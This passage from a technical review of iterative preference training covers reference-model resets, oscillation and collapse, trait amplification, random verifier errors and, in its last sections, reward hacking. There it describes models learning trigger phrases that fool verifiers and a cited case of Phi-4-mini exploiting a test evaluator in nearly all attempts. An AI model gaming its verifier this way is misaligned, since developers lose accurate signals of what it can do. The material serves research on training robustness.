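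In Huang and colleagues' construction, the best response becomes so rare that the training signal nearly vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A fixed reference cannot prevent this. For the policy to get within 0.01 of the highest reward, β must also be roughly 0.01, and such a weak pull toward the reference takes effect only after the best response has almost disappeared.

Resets make it possible to use a large β in every round and still reach the highest reward eventually. Let $C$ be the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its exact solution, the expected reward after $T$ rounds falls short of the maximum by at most

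$$\frac{\beta \ln(2C)}{T}$$

On most prompts, every model along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. The "close enough" condition is demanding, since for $C$ = 5 and four rounds, each round must end within a KL divergence of 0.00008 of its exact solution, about a thousandth of a typical step in the table above. Proofs that particular algorithms meet this condition mostly cover a simplified model, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features, and they treat each response as a single choice.

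The danger is also smaller when responses are graded against an answer key. If all rewards are 1 or 0 and there is only one prompt, the expected reward equals the chance of a best response, so one cannot fall while the other rises. When many prompts share the same weights, the expected reward across them can still rise while the chance of a best response falls on some, because gains on other prompts can outweigh those losses.

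Practice is consistent with the theory. Huang and colleagues list the training of Kimi K1.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models among the procedures that reset the reference. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs on mathematics were stable only when the reference was updated during training.

### Oscillation and collapse over many rounds

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat the reset as a matter of degree. They take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses and a matrix $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is the chance that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the training loop. The first, α, sets how closely the reference follows the latest policy, and the second, λ, sets what share of the comparison samples comes from that policy:

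$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model and $\pi_0$ a fixed source of samples. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 every round resets it fully. Using the IPO loss, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}\,\exp(\eta\,P\mu_t)$$

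Each entry of $P\mu_t$ is one response's average win rate against the samples, and η is 1/β. Chen and colleagues write this η as β, so a larger β in their paper means larger changes, the opposite of its effect in DPO.

Their first result concerns preferences that run in a circle. Suppose response 1 usually beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.5 + $a$. Once the model mostly writes response 1, response 3 wins most comparisons and training shifts towards it. Response 2 then starts to win, and so on. An even mixture of the three is a resting point, but Chen and colleagues prove that the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

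$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

With full resets, this holds whenever any of the samples come from the current policy. With $a$ = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, it holds if η is above 5, which means β is below 0.2.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\left\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \right\rVert_2 < 1$$

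The matrix inside the bars is $P$ with 0.5 subtracted from every entry, and the bars give the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the example this factor is 0.52, so the guarantee needs β above 0.52. For β between 0.2 and 0.52, neither result shows whether training converges from every starting point. Full resets can meet the condition only if every entry of $P$ is 0.5 or λ is zero, and even then the left side equals 1.

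The second result concerns ordered preferences, in which a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and better against some. With full resets, entropy eventually falls in every round and the policy ends up writing only the top response. With α below 1, some variety survives, but less as the factor

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{1-\alpha}$$

grows. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. A more varied reference model does not prevent the concentration in the long run. Chen and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO, although its formulas are less explicit.

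To test the results, they built four-by-four matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of chat responses, comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. This gave 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 ordered ones. They applied the update formula 3,000 times to each. Larger values of α or ηλ produced wider swings on the cyclic matrices and drove entropy towards zero on the ordered ones. The tests used no language model, so they leave out sampling noise and incomplete training. Judging each pair on a different quality also encourages cycles, so the count of 118 is a poor guide to how common cycles are.

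An answer key cannot create a cycle of preferences, because every right answer beats every wrong one and right answers tie. The collapse result assumes a strict ordering, so it does not apply when answers tie. The exact update then moves all the probability to the correct traces and keeps their relative proportions. Oscillation is more plausible when a judge weighs several qualities against each other, but it can still be avoided. *COMAL* (2024) gives a method whose latest policy provably converges under such preferences to one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

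### A proof that iterative DPO converges

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, seem to contradict the warnings about full resets. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles, and that every round reaches its exact solution. Iterative DPO then gets closer to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in every round:

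$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \leq \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Whether this is true depends on what the optimal policy is. Li and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as proportional to $\exp(r)$, but in the last step of their proof they treat it as the policy with the highest expected reward. With one right and one wrong output, the definition gives the right one a probability of 0.73. In the earlier example, the success rate rises past that value, from 0.65 after round 2 to 0.83 after round 3 and 0.93 after round 4. The divergence from $\pi^*$ rises from 0.015 to 0.033 and then 0.19, so the inequality fails.

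The proof does hold if $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on the best responses. In the example, the divergence from that policy starts at 1.61 and falls to 0.90, 0.43, 0.18 and 0.07. But Chen and colleagues call this same limit collapse. Whether it is desirable depends on how many responses share the top reward. If thousands of correct traces share it, the model ends up always succeeding and keeps its variety, but if a judge ranks one reply above all others, the model ends up writing only that reply.

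*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) estimates that, under assumptions about how well the samples cover good responses, on-policy DPO reaches an error of ε in a number of rounds that grows with ln(1/ε). DPO on a fixed dataset instead needs an extra factor of 1/ε² in samples. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

### Whether unmeasured traits grow

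These proofs concern the reward, so they do not cover traits that the feedback ignores, such as tone. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traits grow when models train on their predecessors' outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait's strength out of 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model with that trait.

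With supervised fine-tuning on chat replies or documents, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs on documents showed amplification. Small changes could reverse the result. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when it learned from 26. The general pattern makes sense because a model that perfectly imitates its own samples stays the same.

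In the DPO experiments, by contrast, Roe and colleagues took the preferred responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so the labels favoured whatever set the two apart. Traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when both the weights and the reference carried over from one cycle to the next, but this growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model. The only exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

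Training on task feedback also carries over the weights and the reference, but its labels come from a verifier that chooses between samples from the same model. A trait therefore gains steadily only if it is more common among successes than failures, either because it helps or because it exploits a fault in the verifier. The experiment is good evidence that resets let a favoured trait build up, but it provides little evidence about how often verifier labels favour a trait by accident.

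### Ways to limit drift

The mixing formula of Chen and colleagues suggests resetting the reference only part of the way. If rewards are fixed and each round reaches its exact solution, repeated rounds with a partial reset settle at

$$\pi_{\infty}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

which is the best policy for a fixed reference at strength β(1 − α). In the example with β = 1, a half reset (α = 0.5) gives success rates of 0.40, 0.53, 0.59 and 0.62 over four rounds and levels off at 0.65. With α = 0.75 the limit is 0.93. A partial reset keeps the gradual route and restores a limit on the total change, at the price of a limit on the gain. The direct evidence for it comes only from the small matrices.

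Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested moving references on real models, using trust-region methods that update the reference while training on a fixed dataset. A soft update blends some of the policy's weights into the reference after every training step, and a hard update copies the policy into the reference at regular intervals. A hard update resets every DPO margin to zero, which returns each pair's weight to 0.5. The researchers hoped this would stop training from getting stuck in a phase where the winners lose probability. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model after fine-tuning on chat data.

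| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

The gains are large for DPO and IPO and small for KTO. The fixed-reference scores come from another group's runs with the same set-up, so small differences mean little. Results on older models were less consistent. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation.

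Trust-region DPO lets the policy move away from the starting model. In a test on dialogue, its models moved further away than those trained with ordinary DPO, but they gave better answers at the same KL divergence.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges all the models so far into the reference for the next round by taking a weighted average of their parameters. It learns the proportions with a preference loss, and an extra term keeps them from settling on a single model. Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data for three rounds. They used a reward model to pick the winning responses and, in the main experiment, randomly swapped 10% of the labels. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

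| Reference | Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Learned average | None | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Latest model | 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Learned average | 10% | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

Ordinary resets improved the model in all three rounds when the labels were clean, but with 10% of labels swapped, the third round made it worse. Merging the models improved it in that round instead. A simple average of the models reached 63.7 in the third round, so choosing the proportions accounted for much of the benefit. The learned average scored 63.0 without the term that spreads out the proportions. On prompts from a different dataset, the third round of ordinary resets lowered the win rate from 57.4 to 51.1, while merging finished at 58.7. These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and nobody has yet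 shown that merging helps when an answer key supplies the labels.

Some groups also mix older samples into each round. From the second round on, Li and colleagues trained on data from the two latest rounds. Ahuja and colleagues also carried samples over in their work on proofs, but neither group measured the effect separately. The theory of Chen and colleagues suggests that older samples help prevent oscillation when the reference is at least partly fixed. Older samples do not prevent collapse under ordered preferences if every round fully resets the reference.

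Restarting from the original weights each round, as STaR does, is a more thorough remedy, and the results of Roe and colleagues support it. Only the data carry over between rounds, so side effects in the weights cannot accumulate directly. But a single training run then has to produce the whole improvement over the starting model.

Early stopping needs no change to the method. In the experiment with swapped labels, stopping after round 2 would have avoided the drop in round 3, but with clean labels it would have given up 1.9 points. Developers therefore have to choose the number of rounds by scoring the model on held-out tasks after each round. Recording the KL divergence from $M_0$ as well shows how far the model has moved in total. Some of the held-out tasks should be unrelated to the training, because held-out chat prompts would not have revealed that Lanchantin and colleagues' chat training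 made the model worse at mathematics.

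## Random errors in the feedback

In Fu and Xue's experiment, a third round of training helped when the labels were clean and did harm when a tenth of them were swapped. The damage from wrong labels depends on their cause as well as their number. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response was correct, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by writing a word that makes the verifier accept any answer, but it cannot learn to cause a random error. A wrong entry in an answer key lies between the two, because the error recurs every time the question comes up but the model does not choose its questions.

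### Where the errors come from

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) lists variations in units as another cause. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of that work, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to recheck 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. For problems from one source, the share was over half. The checker had usually rejected these correct responses because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

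A checker's settings affect its error rate too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four configurations of common checkers on rewrites of the reference answer that were mathematically identical to it, so every rejection was a mistake. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

Answer keys can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K (a dataset of marked reasoning steps), and 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

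Thin test suites make the opposite error and accept faulty programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Its original tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer suite rejects, though only about half of those programs have real bugs.

In an environment, a bad plan can succeed by luck and a good one can fail. How often this happens depends on the task. Guessing often succeeds on a multiple-choice question, but it is unlikely to get an agent through a fourteen-turn experiment. Judging a plan by a handful of rollouts adds sampling error. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the programs that grade agents, but no studies of how those programs' errors affect training.

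### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A verifier that checks only the answer also accepts traces with flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26.3% of the correct responses in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B contained flawed reasoning. Lin and colleagues found a similar rate, 27.3%, with a different model and judge. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that judged both the reasoning and the answer agreed with the answer checker on 85% to 90% of responses during training. In some of the disagreements, the teacher rejected the reasoning behind a correct answer. The judges also make mistakes, so all these figures are estimates.

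When a trace reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, its winning label is right if the developer wants only correct answers. If the developer wants valid reasoning, about a quarter of the winners are mislabelled. These errors are not strictly random, because they depend on what the model wrote. Training could in principle favour the flawed reasoning, though it did not in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

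Filtering removes many flawed responses, but it also discards sound ones. In *Beyond Correctness*, a separate model scored the steps of the correct responses, and discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. It also removed 44% of the sound ones, and about 18% of the remaining responses were still flawed.

### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right trace and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verifier's label. The false-positive rate is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong trace, and the false-negative rate is the chance that it rejects a right one:

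$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The average label is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is the average label of correct traces minus the average label of incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect traces equally often. On MATH-500, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its $J$ is 0.90. A language model acting as the verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its $J$ is 0.50.

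GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward. If the true success rate is $p$, that average is about $\rho^+ + Jp$. The $\rho^+$ terms cancel and leave $J(r^* - p)$, which is the clean signal multiplied by $J$.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap between the average advantage of a right trace and that of a wrong one:

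$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jp$$

If both error rates are 0.10, $J$ is 0.8. The gap is then 80% of its size with clean labels on a prompt the model solves half the time, 62% on a prompt it solves 10% of the time, and 26% on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. At 1%, the gap shrinks this much because false positives outnumber true successes and inflate the standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues predict that if $J$ is positive and there is no KL penalty, random errors slow training without changing the final result. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, the final result does change. The errors scale the average reward by $J$, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $J$ = 0.8, β = 1 and a starting success rate of 20%, the success rate reaches 36% instead of 40%, however long training lasts. If each round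 resets the reference, five rounds of exact optimisation at $J$ = 0.8 achieve the same result as four with clean labels.

### Wrong winners and wrong losers

The quality of preference pairs depends on how many labelled winners are right and how many labelled losers are wrong. For example, a verifier might reject 10% of right traces and accept 10% of wrong ones, on a prompt with a true success rate of 10%. Of 100 traces, 10 are right, and the verifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 9 of the 90 wrong traces, so half of the 18 labelled winners are wrong. Only one of the 82 labelled losers, or about 1%, is right.

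In general, the share of labelled winners that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\rho^+}{(1-p)\rho^+ + p(1-\rho^-)}$$

The table gives percentages for four success rates with the same verifier, pairing labelled winners and losers at random.

| True success rate | Winners that are wrong | Losers that are right | Pairs in the right order | Pairs both right or both wrong | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
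| 2% | 84.5 | 0.2 | 15.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 81.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 0.6 |

Random errors in the feedback affect hard prompts most, which is consistent with the judgements of Rao and colleagues' human experts. Easy prompts also yield many bad pairs, but the model has little left to learn from those prompts.

Most of the bad pairs contain two wrong traces, rather than a correct trace marked as the loser. Chance decided which of the two the verifier accepted, so DPO's early updates cancel out over many such pairs. These pairs waste compute and add noise, but they don't consistently train the model to prefer wrong answers. However, STaR and the likelihood term in Pang and colleagues' loss train the model to imitate the winners, so they would raise the probability of every wrong trace the verifier accepted.

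KTO is partly protected from these errors if its weights balance the two classes. In the example, balancing 18 desirable and 82 undesirable traces requires a $\lambda_D$ of about 4.6 when $\lambda_U$ is 1. At the start of training, the average weight on a wrong trace is 0.1 × 4.6 − 0.9, or about −0.4. KTO therefore still lowers the probability of wrong traces on average, although it strongly raises the probability of those mislabelled as desirable.

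If a checker only makes false negatives, every winner is right, even on hard prompts. But at the 10.4% false-negative rate measured on MATH-500, if the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, 48% of the labelled losers are correct answers, probably in an unusual format.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and no KL penalty. They reversed the rewards of all four traces for a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B, however, fell to 0% with only 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ is still 0.4 at that level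 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns of error using GRPO on MBPP. They ran each program against three tests and reversed 10% of the results in different ways. The table gives the best validation score, which is the average share of tests passed minus small penalties for bad formatting.

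| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for a single sample | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing single samples or test results lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, while reversing results for whole groups lowered them by at most 1.4. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the single-sample figures come from only one or two runs each and the validation set has only 90 problems. When results were reversed for whole groups, Qwen3-8B's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of its score without reversals at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger drops.

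Errors that reverse every reward in a group do less damage than errors in single rewards. They turn each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if they happen with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)A$, which is 80% of the clean signal when $\varepsilon$ is 10%. If every trace in a group is correct, the rewards are all equal and GRPO learns nothing from the group, even when all the rewards are reversed. Reversing single rewards in such a group creates false contrasts. With eight correct traces and a 10% chance of error on each label, there is a 57% chance that at least one trace is labelled wrong, and GRPO then makes a correct trace less likely. This matters more as the model improves and more groups become uniform. It also counts against the view of Lv and colleagues that errors on single outputs slow training but barely affect its final result.

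Rad and colleagues reversed individual labels while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, with five runs per setting. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training and 20.8% after two passes with clean labels. With reversed labels, it solved 18.6% at $J$ = 0.7, 13.4% at $J$ = 0 and 0.2% at $J$ = −0.1. At $J$ = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives.

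Their formula for the advantage gap accounts for this difference. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap is 52% of its error-free size with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. Once the model usually succeeds, false negatives shrink the gap more than false positives do, because they then inflate the standard deviation more. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

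This tolerance is also partly specific to Qwen. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B just for writing phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%. They conclude that training mostly draws out reasoning the model learned earlier, and that Llama had learned less of it. Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5's gains from noisy or random rewards did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The score of 72.0% is therefore weak evidence that models in general can learn when 40% of the labels are wrong.

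Wrong answer keys do more lasting harm than errors that change each time. Earlier work had reported only a 5% loss from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong. According to Bridgewater (2026), Zhu and Kang found that many of those answers were right, and measured a loss of over 9% after cleaning the data. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five tests of 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

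The thin tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had a milder effect. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow. However, $J$ is a poor guide to errors that depend on the response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that the pattern of these errors can matter more than their overall rate.

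The remaining differences come largely from how long training runs and how it limits changes to the model. In one set of experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs used a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty but no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Correcting the DPO loss

Most of this evidence comes from policy-gradient training. Direct tests of DPO mainly use swapped preferences, as in Fu and Xue's work on chat. Rao and colleagues, however, ran iterative DPO with a fifth of the answer key replaced by "0". *ROPO* (2024) warns that DPO can amplify wrong labels because it gives extra weight to pairs the model ranks against their labels. KTO's fading gradient should help, but this argument is theoretical. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy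 Feedback?* analyses DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps and finds that the damage depends on the type and rate of noise and on the data.

Conservative DPO assumes that each label is swapped with a known probability ε. If $m$ is the margin, the chance of seeing the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the following loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that chance:

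$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the label smoothing that Xie and colleagues used, except that ε is fixed rather than calculated from visit counts. When ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that the conservative loss is biased, because averaging it over the swaps does not give the clean DPO loss. With ε = 0.1, the average gives the true order a weight of 0.82 and the reverse order 0.18, so it aims for a margin of only 1.5. Their robust DPO subtracts the second term and rescales:

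$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a pair with a true margin of 0.5, the clean loss is 0.474. The robust loss is 0.412 if the label is right and 1.037 if it is swapped. Weighted by the probabilities of these two cases, 0.9 and 0.1, the robust loss averages 0.474, so the label errors cancel exactly on average.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. The bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove on the policy's error grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so keeping the bound the same takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at ε = 0.1 as it would without noise, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The weight in the loss's gradient also cannot fall below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so training never stops widening the margin of a pair. In their tests on film reviews and chat data, DPO got worse at high noise rates,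 and the robust version held up better than both plain and conservative DPO.

Both corrections assume that one trace in every pair is truly better, but verifier errors mostly produce pairs in which both traces are wrong or both are right. If each such pair counts as half right, the appropriate ε for the verifier in the table above is 0.42 on prompts with a 2% success rate, 0.26 at 10% and 0.10 at 50%. A single ε for the whole dataset would therefore be too low for the hardest prompts.

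### The cost of checking again

A second check can add little work if it covers only the labels most likely to be wrong. In the example with a 10% success rate, rechecking the 18 accepted traces out of every 100 with an independent verifier of the same quality cuts the share of winners that are wrong from 50% to 10%, but also discards a tenth of the correct ones. Rechecking the 82 rejected traces would take over four times as many checks to find one correct answer. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, it is better to recheck the rejected traces, because half of them are correct.

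Combining checks reduces random errors only to the extent that the checks fail independently. Running the same rule checker twice repeats its mistakes, and one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Repeating a rollout averages out randomness in the environment, but takes as much compute as the first attempt.

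Measured gains from adding a model to a rule-based checker have been modest. In *TinyV*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only the answers that the rule checker rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. A similar combination in *From Accuracy to Robustness* added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Correcting the source of the errors can take less work. For example, fixing the 18 worst MBPP test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. For wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang found no remedy except checking the answers again.

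## Errors in the feedback that the model learns to exploit

Systematic errors in the feedback, unlike random ones, lead to reward hacking. For example, if a verifier wrongly accepts every trace that contains a certain phrase, each round of training makes the phrase more common.

### How an error reinforces itself

Suppose a verifier for arithmetic problems accepts correct answers and, by mistake, any trace containing "this checks out". The model solves 20% of the problems and writes the phrase in 5% of its traces, whether or not the answer is right. Of 1,000 traces, 50 contain the phrase, and all of them pass. Another 190 pass because they are correct. The phrase therefore appears in 21% of the winners and in none of the losers.

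A model can learn to use a phrase more easily than it can learn arithmetic. Suppose each round of training raises the phrase's frequency to its share of the most recent winning responses, but raises accuracy on new problems by only 5 percentage points.

| | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the phrase | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| Correct traces | 20% | 25% | 30% |
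| Traces the verifier accepts | 24% | 41% | 66% |
| Accepted traces that are wrong | 17% | 38% | 54% |
| The same, if the verifier accepted a random 5% of wrong traces | 17% | 13% | 10% |

The measured success rate rises by 42 points, but the real one rises by only 10. Before training, random errors and the error the model learns to exploit look the same, with 17% of the preferred outputs wrong in each case. As the model improves, random errors matter less, while the exploited error comes to dominate the training data.

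The phrase spreads because the model uses the same weights for every problem. An exact update on a single problem would not favour the phrase over correct answers. Across many problems, though, the phrase works every time, while each correct answer needs its own calculation. Once almost every trace contains the phrase, too few traces fail to contrast with those that pass, so the model also stops learning to solve the problems.

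### Planted errors with known effects

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors to an otherwise exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards uniform groups, then tested them on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage of correct single attempts.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
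|---|---|---|
| No training, temperature 1 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No training, temperature 0.6 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

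Wrongly rejecting one format did almost no lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting near misses, or traces containing the word "Certainly", led to a plateau. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but because nearly every trace was accepted, the feedback did little to improve them. Wrongly accepting traces containing the word "python" led to collapse, because the models began to write code instead of working through the sum and, since nothing ran the code, made up its output.

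To explain the difference, the researchers measured whether traces with a given trigger tend to be better or worse than others under correct rewards:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of traces containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is GRPO's advantage computed with correct rewards. In the earlier group of four traces, the correct trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong trace has −0.58, so a trigger that appears in the correct trace and one wrong trace has a $C$ of 0.58.

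They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each of which already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | $C$ | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

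The last two phrases were about equally unhelpful, but only the common one caused a collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions and never answered. The rarer phrase gradually disappeared because correct traces without it received rewards more often than the faulty verifier reinforced it.

Gupta and Joshi oversimplify these results when they say that the drop in accuracy follows the product of $C$ and the initial frequency. Helpful phrases also reduced accuracy, and the rarer of the two in the table reduced it nearly as much as the common one. The study itself treats frequency and advantage as separate factors.

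A low error rate before training does not make a verifier safe to train on. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first but the trained models did worse. An error has no effect, however, if the model never triggers it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the verifier were exact.

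The error also has to be reliable for models to learn to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, probably because correct answers always passed and so earned more reward on average. All these runs used GRPO-type training. Preference pairs built from the same labels would favour the same triggers, but nobody has measured how quickly the triggers would spread under iterative DPO.

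### Exploits that models found for themselves

The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes cases in which nobody deliberately introduced the error. In one study of programming problems checked by tests, Phi-4-mini eventually exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. It first tried exploits that failed, returned to honest solutions for a while, and then found an exploit that worked. Exploitation developed most readily when honest solutions rarely earned rewards.

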